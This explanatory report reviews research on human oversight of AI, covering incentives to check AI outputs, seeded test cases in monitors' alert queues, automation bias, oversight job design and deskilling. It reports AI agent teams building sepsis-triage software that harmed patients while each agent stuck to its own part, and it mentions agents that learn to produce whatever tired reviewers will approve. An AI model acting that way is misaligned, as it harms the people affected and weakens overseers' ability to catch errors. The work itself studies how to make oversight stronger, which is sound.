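In a hypothetical example, an employer pays an employee a bonus b for every correct result. Checking catches 90% of errors, while submitting the label unread catches none, but checking takes effort the employee values at $1 per document.

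1. If the employee doesn't check, the result is correct with probability 1 − p.
2. If she does, it is correct with probability 1 − 0.1p.
3. Checking therefore raises her expected pay by 0.9p × b.
4. She will check only if this is worth at least $1, so b must be at least 1/(0.9p).

As p approaches zero, the bonus has to grow without limit. The employer also pays it for nearly every document, because nearly every result is correct.

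| AI error rate | Cost per document of a bonus that makes her check | Loss per error that would justify this cost | Loss that would justify checking if the employer could see effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11 | $122 | $11 |
| 1% | $111 | $12,300 | $111 |
| 0.1% | $1,111 | $1.23 million | $1,111 |

When errors become ten times rarer, the loss needed to justify the bonus becomes about 100 times larger. A factor of ten is unavoidable because each check prevents fewer errors. The other factor of ten comes from paying for results instead of effort.

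According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational company might respond by delaying the better system, dropping the human check and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The researchers also found that companies do better with AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the tasks the AI does poorly.

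The numbers assume that the employee can lose only the bonus. A fine of $1,111 for each error would give her the same incentive, and she would rarely have to pay it, but few people would sign such a contract. People also check because they take pride in their work or fear causing harm, which the simple model leaves out. The model explains why good results alone are a poor basis for rewarding vigilance, but it can't be used to predict how many people will stop checking.

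Paying a bonus for each seeded case caught gives an employee more reason to check. Suppose one document in 20 is a seeded case, she can't tell which, and checking catches 90% of them. A bonus of about $22 then raises her expected pay for checking by 1/20 × 0.9 × $22.22, or $1 per document. The employer pays this amount however rare real errors are.

The example is a clear theoretical case of complementarity. Seeded cases give the employee no reason to check unless there is a reward, and the reward becomes unaffordable as the system improves unless cases are seeded. Engineers have to build a way to plant realistic errors, and managers have to tie pay or some other consequence to the results.

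### When someone else is checking too

If each checker independently catches 70% of faults, two catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%, and three catch 97.3%. But people may make less effort when they know that somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing, so the actual gains may be smaller.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether this also happens when the partner is a robot. They asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. In half the conditions, a robot had supposedly inspected the boards first and marked the defects. It marked every defect in the first 240 images and then missed five. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects, while those who worked alone found 4.2.

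The students in both groups uncovered nearly all of each board with the mouse, took their time, and said they had tried hard. Those who followed the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. A camera that tracks where an overseer looks, like the one Uber installed, would probably not have detected this.

Social loafing isn't the only possible explanation, though. By the time the robot failed, the students working alone had seen 72 defects that they had to find for themselves, while the robot had marked every defect shown to the others. Unmarked defects were therefore rarer for the students with the robot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a partner from the effects of rarity and complacency.

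Experiments with two human checkers suggest that the second person's effort depends on whether they can see the first person's result. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search medical-style images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they couldn't see the first inspectors' marks. When they could see them, they searched for less time but found as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone.

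A second person watching at the same time may add little. Cymek reviews two aviation studies in which two-person crews detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a study of a simulated chemical plant, each member of a pair checked the automatic system less than a person working alone did, and the pair together checked it no more than one person.

These results make it hard to say how much a second operator would have improved monitoring of the road in Tempe. But an operator may be less likely to stream a television show when a colleague is in the next seat, so the second person may help more by discouraging distraction than by watching the road.

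For an AI oversight team, hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second is a small software change that helps preserve the value of a second review. In one study of double mammogram reading that Cymek reviews, hiding the first result led to marginally more detected cancers but also slightly more false alarms. A team with little time to investigate false alarms might therefore prefer to show the first verdict.

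### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Oversight teams increasingly use AI agents as well as people. Agents don't get bored or work for a bonus, but they can still leave a problem for someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight coders running on the same model.

In one task, the agents built software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No solution could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about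 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable ones. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator can't safely predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its behaviour in a different task.

Another AI model read the agents' transcripts to find out why the sepsis teams did worse than a single agent. The teams were less likely to test the complete system, to discover that it was harming patients, and to fix the harm they did discover. Each coder kept to its own part. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated how much of the single agent's advantage these behaviours explained across all the models, and did the same for the most promising changes to the team.

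| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught over the ordinary team, in percentage points | Gain left after accounting for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change anyone's files. Having a safety lead helped mainly by restoring the missing behaviours. The project manager also wrote a safety document and shared it before dividing up the work. The document didn't make the agents test more or discover more harm, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable option in both software tasks.

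Two remedies familiar from human organizations did not reliably close the gap. One was having agents review one another's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The other was telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In a separate test on consulting proposals, teams with an independent ethics lead who had authority over them produced more ethical proposals than a single agent did, with one model.

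The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker in the news task, where the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements, although it was instructed to quote evidence for each one. All the agents ran on Anthropic's models. Human teams may not respond in the same way, but Uber's division made a similar change after the crash, creating a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager.

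The experiment varied the organization and kept each model fixed, so it mainly supports the weak claim that organization matters. The size of the gap depended on the model, which is a kind of interaction. But the same combination of lead and document was best for most models and tasks, so a manager could adopt it without knowing which model the engineers had chosen.

### Seeded cases and other remedies

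Psychologists have tried many ways of helping people find rare targets, and most have failed. Becker and colleagues note that showing searchers which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help, and neither did splitting the image into two halves or making people wait before they answered. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Telling searchers to pick the item that most resembled a target in every image did eliminate this gap, but it amounts to a false alarm on every image without a target. The gap came back when other researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item was really a target.

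Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback have worked better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tested, only these bursts improved detection, though they also increased false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, explains that the bursts lead people to expect more targets afterwards. Falsely telling people that they have missed targets has a similar effect, but an employer that did this would probably lose its reviewers' trust.

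Becker and colleagues instead spread the extra targets through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among L-like shapes, and a T appeared in a tenth of the 250 ordinary images. Adding 50 seeded images, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary images about as much as a concentrated burst of targets did, and false alarms stayed rare.

In the second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the seeded images. Detection improved most for a letter that appeared in all of them and not at all for a letter that appeared in none. In an eye-tracking experiment, seeded images raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, but people didn't examine more items. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter in most of the seeded images, which suggests why the benefit depended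 on the letter. In a fourth experiment, the benefit seemed to come from people expecting more targets, not from the feedback.

An oversight team that plants only test cases of password theft in its review queue may get better at noticing password theft but not sabotaged code. It would also overestimate its performance if it judged itself by those cases alone. The test cases need to cover many kinds of harm, and someone has to add new kinds as agents find new ways to misbehave.

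Airports already use such a system, called threat image projection. It inserts fictitious guns and explosives into the X-ray images of travellers' bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take extra training, so the system combines a tool with a work rule, much like the pay example. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and measure their performance, and Becker and colleagues suggest only that it may also help screeners find real weapons.

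Seeding a monitor's alert queue could take a lot of preparation. In the earlier invented example, setting A produced 516 alerts a day, of which 16 were real. Raising the share of harmful cases to 10%, still well below the 25% in Becker and colleagues' first experiment with seeded images, would take about 40 seeded alerts a day. Under the more sensitive setting B, which produced 19 real alerts among 3,018, it would take about 314 seeded alerts a day. Each seeded case has to look like a real agent's session, or reviewers will learn to recognize the fakes and be careful only with those. Reviewers also need a quick way to learn that a case was seeded, before they suspend an agent or wake a colleague because of it.

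## What explanations and interfaces can fix, and what depends on the job

Changing an interface is usually easier than changing a job. An organization can add an explanation to every alert, or hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own, without changing anyone's duties, hours or authority. These changes can prevent some errors, but they help less when reviewers have no time to think or no reason to believe their corrections matter.

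### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a reviewer skips a harmful session because the monitor gave it a low score. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when a reviewer suspends a harmless agent because of a high score.

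Experts are susceptible too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with estimates from an AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

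The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in 7% of the AI-assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of these experts might have changed their answers anyway. But the 7% is a share of all AI-assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong.

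Screen layout can be part of the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. Engineers can reduce that effort. If dismissing an alert takes one click but suspending an agent requires a long form, shortening the form may prevent more harm than improving the detector.

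### What explanations achieved

Explanations may increase people's trust in an AI system whatever they contain. Many researchers expected that people who could see how a system reached its answer would be able to spot faulty reasoning and reject the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, point out that this assumes people study each explanation, which takes effort. People seem to form a general impression of the system's competence instead.

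*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

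It mattered much more who was better at the task to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. One of the studies they included used the same screen and the same kind of participants for different tasks:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
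|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, an oversight team would gain more from hiring or training people who understand the work than from adding information to the screen. But the experiments mostly measured average accuracy, and a person who lowers it might still catch a rare and serious error.

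The same researchers published an update for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature, selected 420 papers and extracted the results. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone.

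Explanations may still not help people catch errors, which is what an overseer is there to do. When an AI system is usually right, people improve their average performance by following it more often, even if they also follow it when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also call these comparisons exploratory, because the experiments that used explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

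Giving people and AI different parts of a task was associated with better results on both measures. This evidence is just as tentative, but it concerns how the work is organized and not only what appears on the screen. Their earlier review had found only three experiments that divided a task in advance.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If people don't think about explanations, a designer can try to make them. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people online, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that each meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for three quarters of the meals. Some participants had no AI, while others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest used one of three designs meant to force them to think. They either answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the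 AI's, waited 30 seconds for its suggestion, or saw it only if they asked.

| Share of correct choices of ingredient | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Designs that forced people to think | 57% | 27% |

The second column shows that people who used the AI with explanations almost never caught errors that about half of the unaided group avoided. Most managers who saw only the first column would buy that AI. The forcing designs recovered only part of the loss in error detection. They did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a delay.

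The designs that forced people to think hardly changed overall accuracy, so their gain on the AI's errors must have come with a small loss when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, people using these designs were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion immediately. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the forcing designs would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. An oversight team might accept that, because missing a serious harm usually does more damage than stopping something harmless.

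People also found the forcing designs more complex, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong advice. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who found the best complete answer (what to remove and what to replace it with) rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

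Judging first would also take more staff time in an alert queue. Monitors save work partly by pointing to the suspicious step in a long log, and reviewers lose some of that saving if they have to form an opinion without this help. In the earlier invented example, ten reviewers had seven minutes for each of setting A's 516 alerts. If an independent judgement took ten minutes, they could review only 360 in the same time. Whether reviewers should judge first therefore depends on staffing. A small team could do so only for the most serious alerts, or for a random sample to measure how often reviewers and the monitor disagree.

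### Five features of good oversight work

Designs that demand more thought need people willing to do it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to make oversight a job people want to do well in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They ran workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience, split into four groups of three. In the first two-hour session, each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. The groups then discussed how it had gone and what they needed. In a second two-hour session, they designed a better screen on paper.

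Most participants began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt useless. On reflection, all four groups preferred to check only well-chosen answers, such as those of students who had narrowly failed. Two groups left out the button for accepting an individual grade, to stop themselves from regrading everything. Each grade would then stand unless someone objected, which turns what Baum and Laux call a gate into a switch. A small change to a screen can evidently affect what people think their job is.

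Faas and colleagues sorted the results using SMART, an existing model of work design named after five features of good work:

- Stimulating work draws on varied skills and has a purpose that people care about. A grading screen could collect the borderline cases, so that overseers can prevent students from failing unfairly.
- Mastery means that people understand the AI and their own role, and find out how well they are doing. The screen could show how the overall distribution of points changes after an overseer corrects the grading scheme.
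- Autonomous work lets people decide how and when to do it, for instance by sorting the answers or saving a difficult one for later.
- Relational work connects people with their colleagues and with those their decisions affect. One group designed a "Board of Shame" where tutors could share odd or funny answers.
- Tolerable work has a manageable load and duties that don't conflict. Overseers could ask the AI to grade an answer again instead of doing it themselves.

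These features can conflict. More freedom may leave people unsure of their role, and a chatty, humanlike AI may make the work less lonely but the overseer's judgement less independent. Some features depend more on the job than on the screen. A good display can make a heavy workload easier to handle, but a supervisor can still assign more than anyone could do. The workshops produced ideas, but nobody measured whether the new screens would help people find more grading errors.

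### Three months of overseeing a study assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed up these ideas in a real job. In a university statistics course, 159 students used an AI assistant for weekly exercises. Eight tutors, who also taught classes and graded work, read anonymized conversations and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. Each had to cover at least five conversations a week. One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings, and the research team held workshops after weeks 6 and 12 and gave the tutors four questionnaires. None of the researchers was on the teaching team.

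By the first workshop, the tutors were generally satisfied with their freedom and found the workload manageable, but they described the task as boring and repetitive. They disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. One complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks.

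| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let them select conversations by features such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control |
| Peer sharing | Let them post a conversation, with a comment, for other tutors | Valued it for creating a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave them comments on their own feedback | Found it useful but wanted comments more often |
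| Save for later | Let them mark conversations to return to | Said little about it, though one used it to discuss cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let them send a student a message, without a reply | Could correct problems more directly, but felt little connection to students |
| Change to the assistant | Used their feedback to revise its instructions once, for shorter explanations and less revealing hints | Saw more purpose in the task but wanted continuing changes |

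Questionnaire scores for mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. Scores for the relational side of the work stayed the same or fell for all but one tutor, even though the tutors praised peer sharing. The researchers suggest that having some contact may have made tutors notice how little the task offered. Scores for stimulation became more varied, so the new screen may have helped some tutors and not others.

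At the second workshop, all eight tutors still questioned whether their feedback mattered. The researchers conclude that no interface can make up for a missing link between an intervention and its effect, which they call "not an interface problem but an oversight problem". An interface can show tutors the result of their feedback only if somebody acts on that feedback.

The lecturer had held back the tutors' feedback to check its quality before students used an assistant that had learned from it. That caution was reasonable because the feedback was inconsistent. One tutor realized they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. An interface can show such inconsistencies and give people a place to discuss them, but someone with authority still has to decide how the assistant should behave.

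Repairing the link would therefore take work from both managers and engineers. Managers would have to set a standard and say who approves changes to the assistant. Engineers would have to turn feedback into tested changes and show each tutor what had come of theirs. Tutors would not know what happened to their feedback without this display, which would have nothing to show unless there was a process for approving changes. The two measures therefore seem complementary, which recalls the factory operators who benefited from authority over faults in their own machines. But this inference rests on one case, and the study did not test the combination.

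The evidence that the new screen helped is weak. The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so their answers could have changed because of practice, the end of term or a wish to please the researchers. All six design changes came at once, and one was to the assistant, not the screen. The mastery questions covered, among other things, whether other people commented on the tutor's performance, and the inbox supplied such comments directly. The doubts about impact are more convincing, because they persisted despite changes intended to remove them.

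The stakes were also low, since a bad answer from the assistant might confuse a student but would rarely do serious harm. Most importantly, the researchers measured how the tutors experienced their work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

A more enjoyable job could lead people to catch fewer mistakes. The filter let tutors concentrate on the conversations they found most stimulating, and some participants in the grading workshops wanted to check whatever was easiest or most fun, but harmful cases may be long and dull. A team that lets reviewers choose their cases could assign part of the queue at random, so that tedious cases also have a chance of being reviewed. Several tutors also enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, and the researchers warn that this could make the tutors' judgement depend on the system they were supposed to assess.

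### Do better jobs catch more errors?

An experiment with simulated delivery drones comes closest to an answer. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people watched ten flights, each of which ended in an emergency. The screen listed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the first nine emergencies, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it selectable.

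The AI was never wrong, so people given a single option were almost always right. They also decided faster, but they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and these differences grew over the session. Narrowing the choice to two or four actions did not clearly improve accuracy. An organization that looked only at the scores would choose the single option, although it prevents people from correcting the AI. If the AI made a mistake, they could only carry it out or do nothing.

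Among the people who had a real choice, each additional point of perceived autonomy on a seven-point scale was associated with about 5 percentage points more correct decisions. Finding the task meaningful was associated with slower decisions but not better ones. Correct decisions may have increased perceived autonomy, rather than the other way around, because participants learned after each emergency whether they had saved the drone, and someone who has just succeeded may feel more in control. *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), the version published at a conference, calls for systems designed around people's psychological needs. The results justify testing such systems, but not yet relying on them for safety.

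*When AI Does the Work* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands judged identical slogans for public health campaigns. Those who believed an AI system had written the slogans found the task less meaningful and were willing to put in less effort. The experiment didn't measure whether people who put in less effort missed more errors. In Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers advise employers to make each person's contribution visible, which is what the tutors had asked for.

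To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign reviewers to different jobs and screens and count how many seeded errors they catch. One group could keep the old job and screen, a second could get only a new screen, a third only a new job in which corrections lead to visible changes, and a fourth both. The trial would have to last months, so that the novelty wears off, and researchers would also have to count the harmless outputs that reviewers wrongly reject. If the new job raised detection whichever screen reviewers used, managers would have a safety reason to improve the job. Joint design would matter more if the best screen depended on the job. For example, having reviewers judge first might help those who see their corrections take effect but only slow down those who don't.

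Such a trial needs far more cases than the statistics course could offer. Telling a 60% detection rate from a 70% one takes about 356 seeded cases under each arrangement, and more in practice because reviewers differ in skill. The eight tutors together reviewed at least 40 conversations a week. If one in ten had been seeded, they would have seen about 48 seeded cases in twelve weeks, and testing four arrangements would have taken about 30 terms. A company with a few hundred reviewers could collect enough cases within weeks and use the remaining months to see whether any improvement lasts.

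## Losing and keeping the skill to oversee

When a machine takes over the work that exercised a reviewer's skill, the reviewer can lose that skill over months or years, or never acquire it. Researchers call this deskilling. It could harm oversight, because people often recognize a machine's mistakes from their own experience of the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft.

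### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

Bainbridge reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which tend to be the routine ones.
2. Operators keep the rest. They watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over needs more skill than ordinary operation, because something has already gone wrong.
4. Routine work used to keep operators in practice, but they no longer do it.
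5. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get before the hardest cases.

The argument covers three different losses:

- Skills fade. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of watching, a former expert may perform like a novice, and may be unable to tell a fault in the plant from the effects of their own clumsy correction.
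- Some people never learn the skills. Operators come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember little of what they learn only in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills.
- People lose track of the current situation. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

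Practice can restore a faded skill, but people who never learned it need to be taught. Even an expert can lose track of the situation and then needs time or information to catch up.

### Do doctors get worse at working without AI?

The best-known evidence of fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting these growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

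The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

However, the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients, which is a serious gap because the reason strongly affects what doctors find. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

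Detection was low on AI days too, at 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already declined. But if the software helps, as those trials found, the low rate on AI days could also be because the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The drop was also uneven. The five women among the doctors account for about two thirds of it, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period.

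*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a "contested first signal" and reports the objection that other measures did not decline significantly. The objection is only half right, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, much like the detection rate, but varied too much for the fall to be statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, didn't change. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), an independent review by a Stanford gastroenterologist, adds that detection was low throughout by American standards, so the result may not apply to other hospitals.

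Two later publications found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones because they count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

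| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. But the software hadn't helped them, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, and afterwards their results didn't differ significantly from where they had started. This is only weak reassurance, because about 17 months had passed and trainees normally improve with practice. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

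Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Experts with decades of practice seem unlikely to lose a skill in three months, but they could easily pay less attention on days without the software. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest the doctors became less motivated and less focused. More practice would do little to restore motivation or focus.

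The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) resembles the Polish situation more closely, because its doctors also worked both with and without AI. It covers three years at one centre that had installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas even seemed to improve. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), the researchers say the studies so far differ too much for a definitive conclusion.

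The Polish situation is more relevant to an oversight team, because if a monitor fails, its reviewers will have been using it the day before.

### Learning a skill with AI

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library new to them, with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

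According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the unaided group 67%. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The unaided group had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably helped them learn.

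Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |
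| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People in the last three groups scored about as well as those without AI, or better. Asking only about concepts took barely longer than handing over all the work, so learning need not take much longer. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure how much anyone would know a month later.

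The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because users don't even need to work out what to ask.

### Losing track of what an agent did

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand work they have just finished with an agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some students had an agent that edited their code, while others had to write the code themselves with help from a chatbot that gave only short, general examples.

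Students who used the agent built a more accurate game but did much worse on questions about their own code. They could review every edit and read summaries of what the agent had done, but this didn't make up for not writing the code. When the students then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did slightly better, because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

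In the study, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better in both groups, but with the agent, their games were no better than novices' games. A manager appointing reviewers therefore can't tell from the finished work alone who could oversee it.

The lost knowledge doesn't seem to come back. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 12 of 29 people who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of 26 who had worked without AI. Both numbers were the same two days later, so the AI users had taken in less from the start rather than forgotten faster.

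Comparable evidence from security work is missing. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports more than a year of fieldwork in a security operations centre, where analysts used an AI companion for the last four months. They reused its output in the closing report in more than 90% of the cases where they used it, and they trusted it more as they adapted it to their needs. These results could mean either that the companion was excellent or that the analysts had stopped checking it.

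### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on AI do less of the thinking that oversight requires, so they get worse at it and approve more of what agents propose. If developers then treat these approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce whatever a tired reviewer will accept.

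Some of this has been measured, for example in experiments on automation bias. Programmers who supervise agents have told researchers that they feel distant from the code and treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions.

The claim that overseeing agents lastingly weakens people's ability to catch agents' errors is an inference. Brain activity while writing an essay doesn't measure that ability, and programmers' own accounts can't show whether they have become worse at the job or it was always this hard. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present the effect on training only as a possibility. Much of their evidence also concerns people who use AI for their own work. Someone who reviews agents' sessions all day is at least practising review, and might get better at it if they learn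 which of their judgements were wrong.

They ask developers to build agents that make people think at important moments, for example by having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Agents should also group related actions for review, leave routine checks to software, and have clear limits on what they may do without approval. Organizations that use agents should have people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and teach them what kinds of error to expect and how to notice when their attention is slipping. These organizations should also provide breaks and rotation, and drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. A reviewer who misses planted errors might get a break, a different task or more training.

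Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi hold that neither group's measures are enough without the other's. This is an argument for designing tools and work together, but they rely on reasoning and don't test the combination.

### Which skills an overseer needs

Some lost skills may not matter. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to become less important. An organization could let a skill go if no one will have to do the task when the AI is unavailable and judging the AI's output doesn't depend on being able to do it.

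People can also learn from AI. The Japanese researchers think their doctors may have learned from the software. Their reply cites a study by Orzeszko and colleagues in which trainees who began with AI later performed better colonoscopies. That study looked back at existing records, so other differences between the trainees could explain the result. The Norwegian trial found no lasting benefit for its trainees.

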